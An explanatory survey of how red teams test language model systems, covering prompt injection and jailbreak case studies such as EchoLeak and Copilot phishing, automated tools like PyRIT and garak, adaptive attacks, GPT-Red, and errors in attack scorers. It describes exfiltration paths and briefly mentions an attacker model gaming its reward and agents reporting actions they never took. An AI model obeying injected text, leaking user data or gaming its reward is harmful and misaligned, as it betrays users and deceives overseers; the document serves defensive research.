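# How human red teamers turn automated findings into demonstrated harm in language model systems

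## What it means to red team a language model system

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. People rarely use one by itself. Someone who asks an assistant to sort an inbox or find a contract is using a language model system, which includes the model, the tools it can call, the data sources it reads, the filters on its input and output, the user accounts, and the interface that displays the answer. An agent is a language model system that takes actions over several steps, such as running code or sending email, and feeds the result of each step back into the model.

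Red teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs act as an attacker, or as a user who could be harmed, to find how a system fails. The practice began in US military simulations of the 1960s meant to anticipate Soviet threats, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), and later spread to computer security, airport security and AI. Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on those operations and is the most detailed account of red teaming from inside a large company.

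Some of those products were models alone and others were whole applications. The difference matters because much AI red teaming tests only the model. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) criticise the field for concentrating on flaws in individual models and overlooking how models, users and their surroundings interact.

### Instructions and data in one stream

An application's developer writes standing instructions for the model, called the system prompt. Software combines these with the user's request and any documents the task needs, and the model receives all of it as text. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many security weaknesses in these applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

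Databases once had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the input as a command. Language models have no such guarantee, because they only predict the next token (a small piece of text) from all the text so far. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts for this reason that there will ever be a complete fix. The post describes a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged component that a less privileged outsider can steer.

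A jailbreak is input from a user that gets a model to produce what its developer has told it to refuse. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker is the system's user, who might be trying to extract the system prompt or misuse a tool. In an indirect injection, someone else plants the text in content the model reads, and the user is often the victim. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV so that a recruiter's screening system approves it. Jailbreaks and prompt injection can overlap, since injected text may use a jailbreak technique to override the system prompt.

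Whether a piece of text is an attack depends on what the user asked for and who sent the text, as well as on its wording. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a document with a line asking the reader to send a completed report to a given address. If the user wants a summary, that line is material to summarise, but if the user tells the agent to carry out the document's instructions, it is a legitimate command. Similarly, a request for details of a stock market listing may be routine from a colleague but an attack from a stranger.

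### One email assistant in several products

Suppose an assistant summarises email, and the model follows hidden text in a message from a stranger. The model can fail in exactly the same way even when the software around it changes.

The simplest email assistant reads one message, has no tools or memory, and shows plain text to its user. If hidden text in the message asks for a silly phrase, the phrase appears in the summary, but no data leaves the mailbox. Even then, the failure is harmless only if nobody relies on the part that changed. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, an injected instruction makes the summary of a $500 invoice report a total of $50.

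An injected email can do more harm when the assistant displays links. *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, a March 2026 report by the security company Permiso, describes tests of Microsoft's Copilot assistant through the summarise button in Outlook, the chat pane beside the inbox, and Teams. With the summarise button, Copilot refused the most blatant injection but became less predictable as emails grew longer and more natural. It was usually more cautious in the chat pane. In Teams, it was the most likely to give a normal summary with the attacker's content attached. That content could include a fake security alert and a link, and it appeared in a panel that users trust more than email. In some cases Copilot also fetched recent internal messages and put them into the link, so that one click would have sent them to the attacker. Microsoft reproduced the behaviour and finished rolling out its fix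 on March 11, 2026. Permiso gives no success rates, so the tests show that the three interfaces behaved differently but not how often each one failed.

An attacker can do more harm if the assistant can send mail. NIST describes hidden instructions that make a model forward private messages, or send the malicious email to all of the user's contacts so that it spreads as a worm. If the assistant also has long-term memory, it could store a rule to copy every invoice to an outsider. It may then treat that rule as trusted guidance in later sessions, and deleting the original email will not remove it.

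Taking tools away from an agent is a sound defense, but it doesn't block every way to steal data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent that cannot send email cannot be hijacked into sending it. Microsoft 365 Copilot could not send email on its own when researchers at Aim Security built an attack on it in January 2025, but they still got private data out. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. An email worded like ordinary business correspondence passed the filter for injected instructions. Copilot later retrieved the email while answering the user's question and put private data in the web address of an image. The user's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the data out without a click. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025 and knew of no exploitation against customers.

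To estimate the damage, David C recommends imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. EchoLeak suggests counting anything the interface loads automatically as one of those tools. David C also passes on a design rule from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email would have no more access than the stranger does.

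### From a hit to an impact

Testers often start with an automated battery, a set of attacks that software sends and usually scores. A hit is an attempt that the scorer marks as successful, before anyone has checked it. The scorer may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, or a judge model, which is a language model used to decide whether an attack succeeded.

An automated scorer can mark a response as a successful attack even when the response does little harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, describe a model that is asked for fake news and writes a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, noting that it is false. A scorer that only looks for refusals counts this as a success. The researchers ran eight scorers on the same 520 responses from Meta's Llama-3 model, and the attack success rate, here the share of attempts that each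 scorer marked as successful, ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The study's only human annotator put it at 5.0%. Another annotator might have reached a different figure, but that would not change the gap between the scorers.

A confirmed weakness is a flaw that testers have reproduced, separated from duplicates and traced to a cause, which may lie outside the model. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes an email assistant that submitted the contents of dozens of sensitive messages to an attacker's online form when its user asked for a summary of recent mail. The injection exploited the model, but Willison puts the root cause in a rule that let the interface load images from a Google domain. That domain also hosts forms, and a request for an "image" could fill one in. A battery of automated tests might succeed hundreds of times with differently worded emails, all relying on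 that one rule.

An attack path is a sequence of weaknesses in which each step gives the attacker what the next step needs. Impact is the harm at the end of the path. In EchoLeak, the attacker could influence Copilot's answer after getting past the injection filter. A gap in the link filter let an outside address stay in that answer. Automatic image loading meant the user didn't have to click a link, but the browser still blocked unknown domains, so the researchers sent the request through a Microsoft Teams service that the browser allowed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) observes that every component in such a case can look legitimate in isolation. Testing the components one at a time would therefore probably miss the path. Even when the whole path is known, people can disagree about its severity. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, and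 the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5.

### Microsoft's scheme for describing an attack

Bullwinkel and colleagues record attacks under five headings. The system is the model or application under test. The actor is the person the red team imitates, who may be a scammer or an ordinary user with no bad intent. The third heading covers tactics, techniques and procedures, which are the broad stages of the attack, the methods, and the exact steps for reproducing it. The team matches these where possible to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacks on computer systems, and ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. The weakness is what made the attack possible, and the impact is what results from the attack.

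Their own illustration is an email assistant that a scammer manipulates into showing a malicious link. The table sets that example beside EchoLeak.

| Heading | Assistant that shows a malicious link | Microsoft 365 Copilot before the EchoLeak fix |
|---|---|---|
| System | Summarises a user's email | Reads email and internal files; its interface loads images |
| Actor | Scammer | Outsider with no account who can send an email |
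| Tactics and techniques | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection, evasion of two filters, relay through an allowed service |
| Weakness | Model does not reliably separate instructions from data | The same, plus gaps in the filters and in the rule on allowed domains |
| Impact | Stolen data or malicious software, if the user clicks | Private data reaches the attacker without a click |

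The model's weakness is the same in both columns. Everything that makes the second case worse comes from the software around it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting with impact, the last part of the scheme, and working backwards to the paths that could lead to it. The same model might help a novelist in one product and summarise patient records in another, and the second product deserves more of a tester's time. Testers can also narrow the search by considering what the model can do. Larger models can often read instructions in base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, but a smaller model may not understand them, in which case testing it with such attacks would be a waste of time.

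The scheme has no heading for how often an attack works or for what the user had asked the system to do. In Chang and colleagues' examples, the user's request can determine whether there was an attack at all.

### Red teaming and benchmarking

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets testers compare many models. Red teaming takes more human effort and makes results somewhat harder to compare, but it looks for harms specific to one system, including harms nobody has defined yet. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a benchmark can measure only the kinds of harm people had already defined when they built it. When models became more persuasive, their team had to work out how a scammer might use that ability before anyone could measure it. A red team's discovery can then become a benchmark task.

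Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions drawn from attack success rates rest on comparisons of unlike quantities or on poor measurements. For example, one scorer used by Wan and colleagues made Llama-2 look more vulnerable than Llama-3 (4.4% against 1.9%), though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Another scorer reversed the order (3.5% for Llama-2 against 7.7% for Llama-3), while the human labels showed hardly any difference.

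A large benchmark does not necessarily test many kinds of attack. LLMail-Inject, a collection from a public competition to attack an email assistant, contains 208,095 unique attack samples organised around four scenarios. Chang and colleagues classified the attacks in nine benchmarks, including LLMail-Inject, by nine properties, such as whether the attack waits for a condition or alters the agent's memory. They found that 13% of the possible pairings between categories appeared in none of the benchmarks. The developer of an assistant with memory can learn very little about the risk of memory attacks from a low attack success rate on a benchmark that doesn't include them.

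Software can fill some of these gaps. The same researchers first worked out which properties to vary, then used their classification to automatically generate variants of 40 existing benchmark cases. Some variants succeeded where the originals had not.

### The claim about people and machines

Many practitioners would recognise a division of labour in which machines provide breadth and repetition, and people set goals, combine findings and judge results. Bullwinkel and colleagues come close to stating this outright. In their account, tools such as Microsoft's PyRIT generate variations, run attacks, score responses, and repeat attempts often enough to estimate how likely a failure is. People choose which risks matter, design attacks that span a whole system, and assess answers in fields such as medicine, where the team found that models were less reliable judges.

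According to *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, a survey from the bank Capital One (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), expert testers devise creative attacks but are expensive, and crowds of hired testers tend to rely on templates that add little coverage. The survey cites an experiment in which human panels were far better than automated methods at attacks spread over several conversational turns, but notes that newer automated methods for such attacks have appeared since.

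Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds more recent support, drawing on a year of red teaming against deployed agents. Several operations produced complete attack paths that led from outside content to serious impact, such as data theft, with no human action after someone started the agent. Microsoft warns that evaluating the model alone will not reveal such paths. This is a strong argument for testing whole systems but a weaker one for using human testers, because a program can also attack a whole system.

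The claim could be partly wrong. A program might learn to combine weaknesses into an attack path but still be poor at telling a serious impact from a trivial one. By 2025, programs could already do some of the work once left to people. NIST describes setups in which an attacker model and a judge model refine jailbreaks without human intervention, and Purpura and colleagues mention RedAgent, a system that tailors its attacks to each target agent. Bullwinkel and colleagues offer lessons from their own operations but report no controlled trial comparing people with programs.

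## What automated test batteries produce and where they stop

A tester learns very little from a single malicious email that fails against an assistant. The model might respond differently to the same email an hour later, and thousands of other wordings might work. Automated batteries address both problems by trying many wordings and repeating each one. Bullwinkel and colleagues credit the open-source PyRIT toolkit with moving their team from fully manual probing to red teaming with automated support.

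### From a goal to a hit log

A battery needs a goal, a source of attacks, ways to change their form, a connection to the target, a scorer and a report. Microsoft designed PyRIT so that testers can swap most of these parts independently. To find out whether an assistant will reveal its system prompt, for example, a tester chooses a dataset of requests and then an attack, which in PyRIT means the procedure that coordinates everything else. Some attacks send one message, while others send several over the course of a conversation. Crescendo, one of the latter, begins with harmless questions and gradually escalates towards the forbidden one.

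Before sending a message, PyRIT can run it through converters, which translate the text, rephrase it, or place it in an image or Word document. PyRIT then sends the result to a target, which is often a language model. In a test of indirect injection, the target can be a storage account where PyRIT leaves a file for the assistant to read later. A scorer then judges the response, for example on whether the system blocked the message or the attack achieved its goal. PyRIT stores the conversations and scores in a database, partly because multi-turn attacks need the earlier messages.

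A team using PyRIT has to decide how to assemble these parts. garak, a free scanner from the chip company NVIDIA, is closer to a ready-made battery. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* reports more than 190 probes. Each probe sends prompts designed to expose a particular weakness, such as leaking data or inventing software packages that don't exist. By default, garak runs every active probe and collects five responses to each prompt.

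Detectors then score the responses. Most detectors use a classifier or look for keywords, according to garak's *FAQ*. By default, garak counts any score of 0.5 or higher as a hit, according to *Scan evaluation*. In an example from *Reading the results*, a keyword detector for profanity about mental disability flagged 3 of 20 responses, so garak reported a failure rate of 15%. garak records such failures in a separate hit log, where a human tester would normally start.

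That 15% is a share of the responses to one probe, as one detector scored them. The FAQ answers "No" to the question of whether garak's results have scientific validity, and warns against comparing scores from different probes. garak's *Calibration* describes a partial remedy. The developers run the same probe and detector on a reference group of recent models, then express the target's result as a Z-score:

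Z = (target's pass rate − average pass rate of the reference models) ÷ standard deviation of the reference models' pass rates

For example, if the reference models pass 60% of attempts on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a target that passes 70% has a Z-score of +1. A target that passes 30% would get the same Z-score if the reference average were 20%. The score can help a developer choose between models, but it can't show that the chosen model is safe enough for a particular product.

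### Static attacks and search

The simplest batteries use static attacks, which are fixed in advance. They take little compute to run and are easy to repeat after a repair. But developers can tune a defense to the same attacks, or to very similar ones, so a low attack success rate may only reflect that tuning. Adaptive attacks are revised according to how the target responds. Many current tools offer both kinds. PyRIT, for example, includes Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which one model rewrites an attack in several ways and the software drops the least promising branches.

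In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues measured how much the choice of method changes the result. They describe adaptive attacks as a four-step loop: propose candidates, score them, select the best, and update the method for the next round. In their search attack, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts after receiving the target's responses and a score from 1 to 10 from a separate critic model. The finer scale matters because a yes-or-no score would not distinguish between attempts until one succeeded.

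The researchers ran this search on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates agents using workplace and travel tools. Each scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's task, and the attacker plants text in something the agent reads. The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. For the static comparison, the researchers used a standard attack template included in the benchmark.

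The researchers also tested seven defenses, three of which appear in the table below. Spotlighting marks trusted text so that the model pays more attention to it. PIGuard is a classifier that screens text for injections. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes any of the same tool calls, MELON classifies the instructions as coming from the content and not from the user. Each attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded.

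| Model | Defense | Static attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 35% | 100% | 14 |

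The medians leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so they understate the effort needed against the harder targets.

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, either with no defense or with any defense the researchers tried. The search attack's success rate against the same model ranged from 47% to 81%. A developer with only the static results would have no reason to prefer one defense to another, or to add one at all. The search results show differences between the defenses, but a developer also needs to know how much each defense reduces the model's useful work. PIGuard limited the search attack's success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro to 71%, but AgentDojo's measure of useful work fell from 74% to 39%.

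The search also had far more attempts than the static template, so some of the gap might come from volume alone. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, report an experiment at OpenAI that helps separate the effect of volume from that of feedback. They gave an attacker model a fixed number of queries, either as independent attempts or as a sequence in which it could see each result before trying again. The sequence succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. The tasks were different, since the attacker was trying to make a chat model break its higher-priority instructions, but the result suggests that feedback helps beyond the effect of extra attempts.

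An attack success rate depends on the attacker's budget and information as well as on the target. Against Llama 3.3 70B with MELON, the search in Nasr and colleagues' study reached a 76% success rate without any information about the defense. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew exactly how MELON worked, because the search then found text that caused no malicious behavior when the agent was only summarising.

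An outsider may have less of both. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the filters, their search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which someone emailing a stranger's assistant would not normally see. They chose generous conditions deliberately, to test whether a defense could be broken, not how much effort that would take. A determined attacker could still get some feedback by practising on a separate copy of the same product.

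### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

A search attack leaves the model that writes the attacks unchanged, so the next search starts with the same skills. Reinforcement learning adjusts that model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely, so the attacker keeps what it learns. Nasr and colleagues trained attackers this way against several defenses. One attacker raised its score by making the target repeat a string, without defeating the defense, so an attacker in training needs strict rules about what counts as success.

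OpenAI used reinforcement learning on a much larger scale to train GPT-Red, an attacker model it described in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent OpenAI production model. They trained the attacker and the models it attacks at the same time, a method called self-play.

In each round, the training software picks a task, a defender model, a place to insert the attack, and a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside server. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original content at the insertion point. It writes an attack to a file, tries it on the defender, reads the result, and revises the file. After it submits a final version, the software checks that the attack is valid, inserts it, and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves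 the goal. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it can't do well by ignoring everything it reads.

Early versions of the training used a single defender, and the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding many defenders, especially ones with different strengths, pushed the attacker to look for each model's particular weakness. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks that worked against one did not always work against the other eight. A human tester who finds a successful attack on one model therefore needs to repeat it on another before assuming that both share the problem.

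The threat model lets GPT-Red control only one tool response or a small set of unprivileged files. For example, it might control a web page's text but not the search tool that returns the page. Programs and judge models enforce these limits, and an invalid attack earns nothing. For jailbreaks, the checks also reject a request that already contains the forbidden material and only asks for a translation, since the answer would give the user nothing new.

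GPT-Red sometimes has access to the defender's full record of actions and the probability the defender assigned to each piece of text. This information makes training more efficient, but a real attacker would rarely have it.

Training improved the attacker. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and a GPT-5.5 without this training the same tools and ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent. They did about equally well on the easier tasks, but GPT-Red kept finding attacks after GPT-5.5 stalled. Each model had only three runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain. GPT-Red also found more working attacks than human red teamers in scenarios from a public competition and manipulated a real vending machine agent.

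One of GPT-Red's more complex attacks imitates the defender's reasoning, so that the defender treats an outsider's plan as its own. OpenAI included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6, and resistance to this type of attack rose from 5.2% in the older GPT-5.1 to 95.9%. In the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded. OpenAI ran that test without the protections it puts around the model in its products, so an attacker would probably do worse against the products.

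Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks, and that people may find scenarios or classes of attack it misses. Its training makes such gaps likely, because GPT-Red becomes very good at writing text for a given place and purpose, but the training software chooses both. A red team starting on a new product has to work out the place and purpose itself, including how an outsider could get text there.

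### Dreadnode's run against Llama Scout

Even with good attacks, someone has to choose among them, write the scripts and collect the results. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe an agent that does this work. Their company, Dreadnode, has given it more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways to change a prompt and 130 scorers. The operator describes an objective in ordinary language, and the agent writes the code, runs the attacks and produces a report.

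In the case study, the agent attacked Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, with 68 goals that covered harmful content and bias. It combined three attack methods with five treatments of the prompt, including leaving it unchanged. It ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, and reported 573 findings and an attack success rate of 85%. The run took about three hours with a single operator, according to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*.

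The three hours are elapsed time. The operator only had to describe the objectives and review the results, and Dheekonda and colleagues don't say how long that took. They contrast the run with weeks of manual work, but nobody did the same assessment by hand for comparison. They also expect a test of all their attack methods and harm categories to take days. Still, one person ran hundreds of attacks in an afternoon without writing code, which is a real saving, though its size is unknown.

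The 85% figure is 573 findings divided by 674 attacks, but the same results include only 401 full jailbreaks and 20 cases of partial compliance. The other 253 attacks ended in refusal. If each finding comes from a separate attack, at least 152 findings must be refusals, which matches the number of findings rated "low" severity. Counting only full jailbreaks gives an attack success rate of 59.5%.

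Success rates for individual methods seem to use yet another denominator. Dheekonda and colleagues report 100% for two of the three attack methods and 96% for the third, which cannot average to 85%. These rates may be the share of goals that each method achieved at least once. In their breakdown by prompt treatment, base64-encoded prompts succeeded 75% of the time and unaltered prompts 80%, so changing the form of an attack doesn't always help.

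Moonshot AI's Kimi model both wrote the attacks and judged the answers. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the choice was partly practical, because more cautious models sometimes refuse to write attacks even for legitimate testing. The report notes that Llama Scout dates from April 2025 and that success against it is weak evidence about current frontier models.

The severity ratings combine the category of the goal with the judge's score for how fully the model complied. A job advertisement in gendered language received the maximum score of 1.0 and a "high" rating. The run produced 232 "critical" findings in the same way. Yet the target was a model on its own, with no mailbox or customer records to expose. Some answers, such as self-harm instructions, could be dangerous in themselves, but the ratings don't show that malicious code works or gives an attacker anything new.

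### Flaws in the surrounding software

A battery that tests a complete application can still miss why an attack works. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* describes a deliberately vulnerable chatbot that the security consultant Tanguy Snoeck built with tools for checking the weather, fetching documents and sending email. The application gave the model each user's tool permissions but relied on the model to enforce them, and no code checked those permissions before a tool ran.

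Snoeck tested the chatbot with Promptfoo, an open-source tool in which one model writes attacks and another grades the responses. In the first report, the chatbot passed 93.33% of the tests. Snoeck reviewed the results by hand, found a successful attack that the grader had missed, and lowered the figure to 86.66%. When Snoeck used a method that revised its attacks, the corrected pass rate fell to 73.3%.

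The percentages show how often the attacks got the model to break the rule. The flaw is the missing permission check, which exists whether the pass rate is 73% or 100%. Adding that check to the code would block all these requests, however an attacker worded them. Promptfoo's test categories pointed towards access control, but locating the cause required knowledge of the code. Someone who knew only the pass rate might have tried to fix the problem by rewriting the system prompt.

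Attacks that pass through several components are harder to see from the model's responses. Some garak probes test for output that could attack other software, such as malicious code for a web page. A detector can find that code in a response, but whether the code would run depends on the interface that displays it. A battery that read only Copilot's answers during the EchoLeak attack might have recorded the outside web address as a hit. It would not have found the route through Teams, which depended on the browser's rules rather than the model's output.

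For similar reasons, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends PyRIT as only one part of a strategy for testing agents. It considers PyRIT's tests especially useful to repeat whenever a team changes a model, a prompt or a filter. A battery suits this work because the team already knows which failures it is looking for.

### The consequence of a success

In AgentDojo, an attack succeeds when the agent carries out the attacker's task in the simulated environment. Snoeck's chatbot also used invented data, so its hits exposed no real documents. These setups make the tests safe and easy to repeat, but a battery would count the same tool call as one success whether it sent out a company's lunch menu or its customer list.

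garak's developers are working on scans that take account of the setting. Their approach allows for different requirements in different systems, and first checks what a model does without any attack. If the model already gives out the material when someone simply asks for it, an attack that obtains the same material has added nothing. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes the feature as "experimental and incomplete as of July 2026".

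garak now has a probe called Agent Breaker, which uses a model to examine each of an agent's tools for weaknesses and write attacks that exploit them. A judge model then determines whether the attack worked from the agent's response, so the result can be wrong if the agent reports an action it didn't take.

Dreadnode's *Red Teaming an Agent* describes a method that avoids this problem by checking which tools ran and with what inputs. The method also searches for sequences of tool calls, such as reading a private file and then sending it out, so it can find some attack paths without a person designing them. The tester has to connect the search to the agent and supply a record of the tool calls. The search would still miss a flaw that doesn't appear in that record, such as a browser rule that trusts the wrong website.

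## Sorting automated hits into confirmed, distinct weaknesses

An overnight battery of automated tests on an email assistant might produce several hundred hits. Some will be scoring errors, some will be hard to repeat, and many will show the same flaw in different words. A tester has to rerun the attacks, read the responses, group the duplicates, find what caused them, and decide whether someone could use that cause to do harm.

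Automated hits on a language model are harder to sort than flaws in ordinary software. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that conventional security flaws are usually reproducible, explainable and easy to rate. When a prompt draws an apparently harmful response from a model, a team may not know why it worked or how often it would work again. People may also disagree about whether the response is harmful.

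### Rerunning a hit

Because a model's responses vary, a failed replay doesn't prove that the original hit was false. An attack that works one time in ten will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

Some harms can't be confirmed from a single response. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an image generator for gender bias with prompts that mentioned a secretary and a boss but not their genders. Any bias would appear only in the proportions of men and women across many images, so the team generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the genders by hand.

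### Errors in the scorer

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated scorers with human labels. The harder of the two datasets had 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, none of them outright refusals. People had labelled 73 of these responses as successful jailbreaks.

One scorer, from the benchmark JailbreakBench, asks a judge model for a single overall verdict. It agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, but Mu's percentages imply that 30 of the 85 responses it marked as successes were actually failures. It also missed 18 real successes. These errors partly cancel out, so its attack success rate would be 26% of responses, against 22% from the human labels. That small gap would give little sign of a problem, but a tester working through the hits would find that about a third were false. The 18 missed successes wouldn't be in the hit log, so a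 tester should also read a sample of the attempts scored as failures.

The best scorer, JADES, splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the response answers each one. It marked 77 of the same responses as successes, 10 of them wrongly, and missed 6 real successes. Both scorers used the same judge model, so the improvement came from the scoring procedure. JADES also did best on the other dataset, but its developers built that one, so the result on the harder dataset is more convincing.

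An answer's style can also affect a judge model's rating. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) compares ratings of ordinary answers with those of sad, cheerful, angry and fearful versions, and finds that the size of the change in ratings depends on the judge. The judges rated answer quality, not jailbreak success, so this is only indirect evidence of errors in hit logs.

A scorer may be designed to detect the wrong kind of harm. Many automated attackers rely on content-safety models, which are trained to recognise material such as abuse and sexual content. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, argue that these models are likely to miss malware or data theft because their training data contains few examples of either.

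Scorers that check an agent's actions avoid some of these problems, but they make mistakes too. Nasr and colleagues used AgentDojo's automatic checks in a public attack competition and found cases where the checks failed, so human judges ruled on submissions that competitors appealed. An appeals process is good at finding successes that the software rejected, but competitors have no reason to appeal a success they didn't deserve. The researchers also checked their attacks by hand for any that had exploited the scoring.

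Human judges also need the right knowledge. Bullwinkel and colleagues had the same trouble with judge models in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as in medicine, though the models handled simple tasks such as spotting hate speech well. In several operations, the team brought in subject experts because neither its own members nor a model could assess the risk. A tester without medical training can see that a model has answered a question about a dangerous drug combination, but may not know whether the dose is right. The operations date from 2024 or earlier, and models have improved greatly since, so fewer cases may now need experts.

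### Whether a jailbroken answer is any use

A jailbreak can get past a refusal and still produce a wrong answer. Testing this directly is difficult, since few people can grade weapon instructions and nobody should try them out. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used harmless questions with known answers instead. They made models refuse to discuss mathematics or biology, broke the refusals with eight jailbreaks, and checked the answers. They defined the loss as:

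Jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy of jailbroken answers) ÷ normal accuracy

If a model normally gets 90% of questions right but 45% when jailbroken, the tax is 50%. The accuracy of the jailbroken answers excludes refusals, so the tax is separate from how often the jailbreak works.

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy on mathematics by as much as 92%. Attacks that rewrote the question heavily tended to reduce it the most, while many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, had little effect. The researchers found no clear relationship between a jailbreak's success rate and how much it reduced accuracy. They also reworded mathematics problems to involve subjects such as bombs, which Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to answer. Two jailbreaks got answers to more than 99% of these problems, but accuracy was as much as 26% lower than on problems reworded around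 harmless oddities such as unicorns. Strange wording alone therefore doesn't explain the drop.

In that study, the jailbreak tax was no lower for larger Llama models, but newer evidence from Anthropic suggests that more capable models lose less accuracy. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice biology questions. They tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best score, as a persistent attacker might. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost only 7.7%. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, which weaker models often failed to decode.

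The strongest attack in the study, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, uses automated search to find text that gets a question past a safety classifier. It reduced the performance of Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking by about 2%, so a tester can't dismiss a hit on a strong model by assuming that the jailbreak made the model less capable. The loss may be larger on tasks with many steps. In a preliminary experiment, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 on an agent task by an average of 40%.

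Both studies use harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. Even a correct answer might give an attacker no more than a web search would. Nikolić and colleagues raise this problem but do not try to solve it.

### A chatbot and a user in distress

Some harms can't be judged by comparing a model's response with a correct answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe tests in which red teamers held long conversations with a chatbot while playing distressed users who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice, or expressed an intention to self-harm.

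None of these users is attacking the system. A scorer that looks for banned content might pass a reply that leaves a grieving person feeling dismissed. A sentence that is kind early in a conversation could also be alarming after the user has mentioned self-harm. The team was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on written guidelines for judging such replies more consistently. The guidelines describe each scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky behaviour, and rank the possible harm to the user by severity.

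The team argues that only people can assess the full range of interactions users might have. It reports no results from these conversations, so we don't know how often the chatbot failed or whether a judge model would have detected the failures. A judge model could presumably apply much of the guidance once experts had written it, but people would still have to decide what to include and check that the model applies it sensibly. Reading such material all day is also hard on testers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend letting them step away and giving them mental health support.

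### Thousands of attacks, a few techniques

A log with no scoring errors can still contain mostly duplicates. Developers often collect successful injections and train an agent to resist them. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when most of the injections in that collection are duplicates.

The researchers compared two attackers trained by reinforcement learning. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first, RL-Hammer, to test defenses that had held up against static attacks. The second comes from *PISmith* (2026), which measures the attacker's strength by how often it succeeds within one or ten attempts. Both attacked a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282, despite making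 twice as many attempts.

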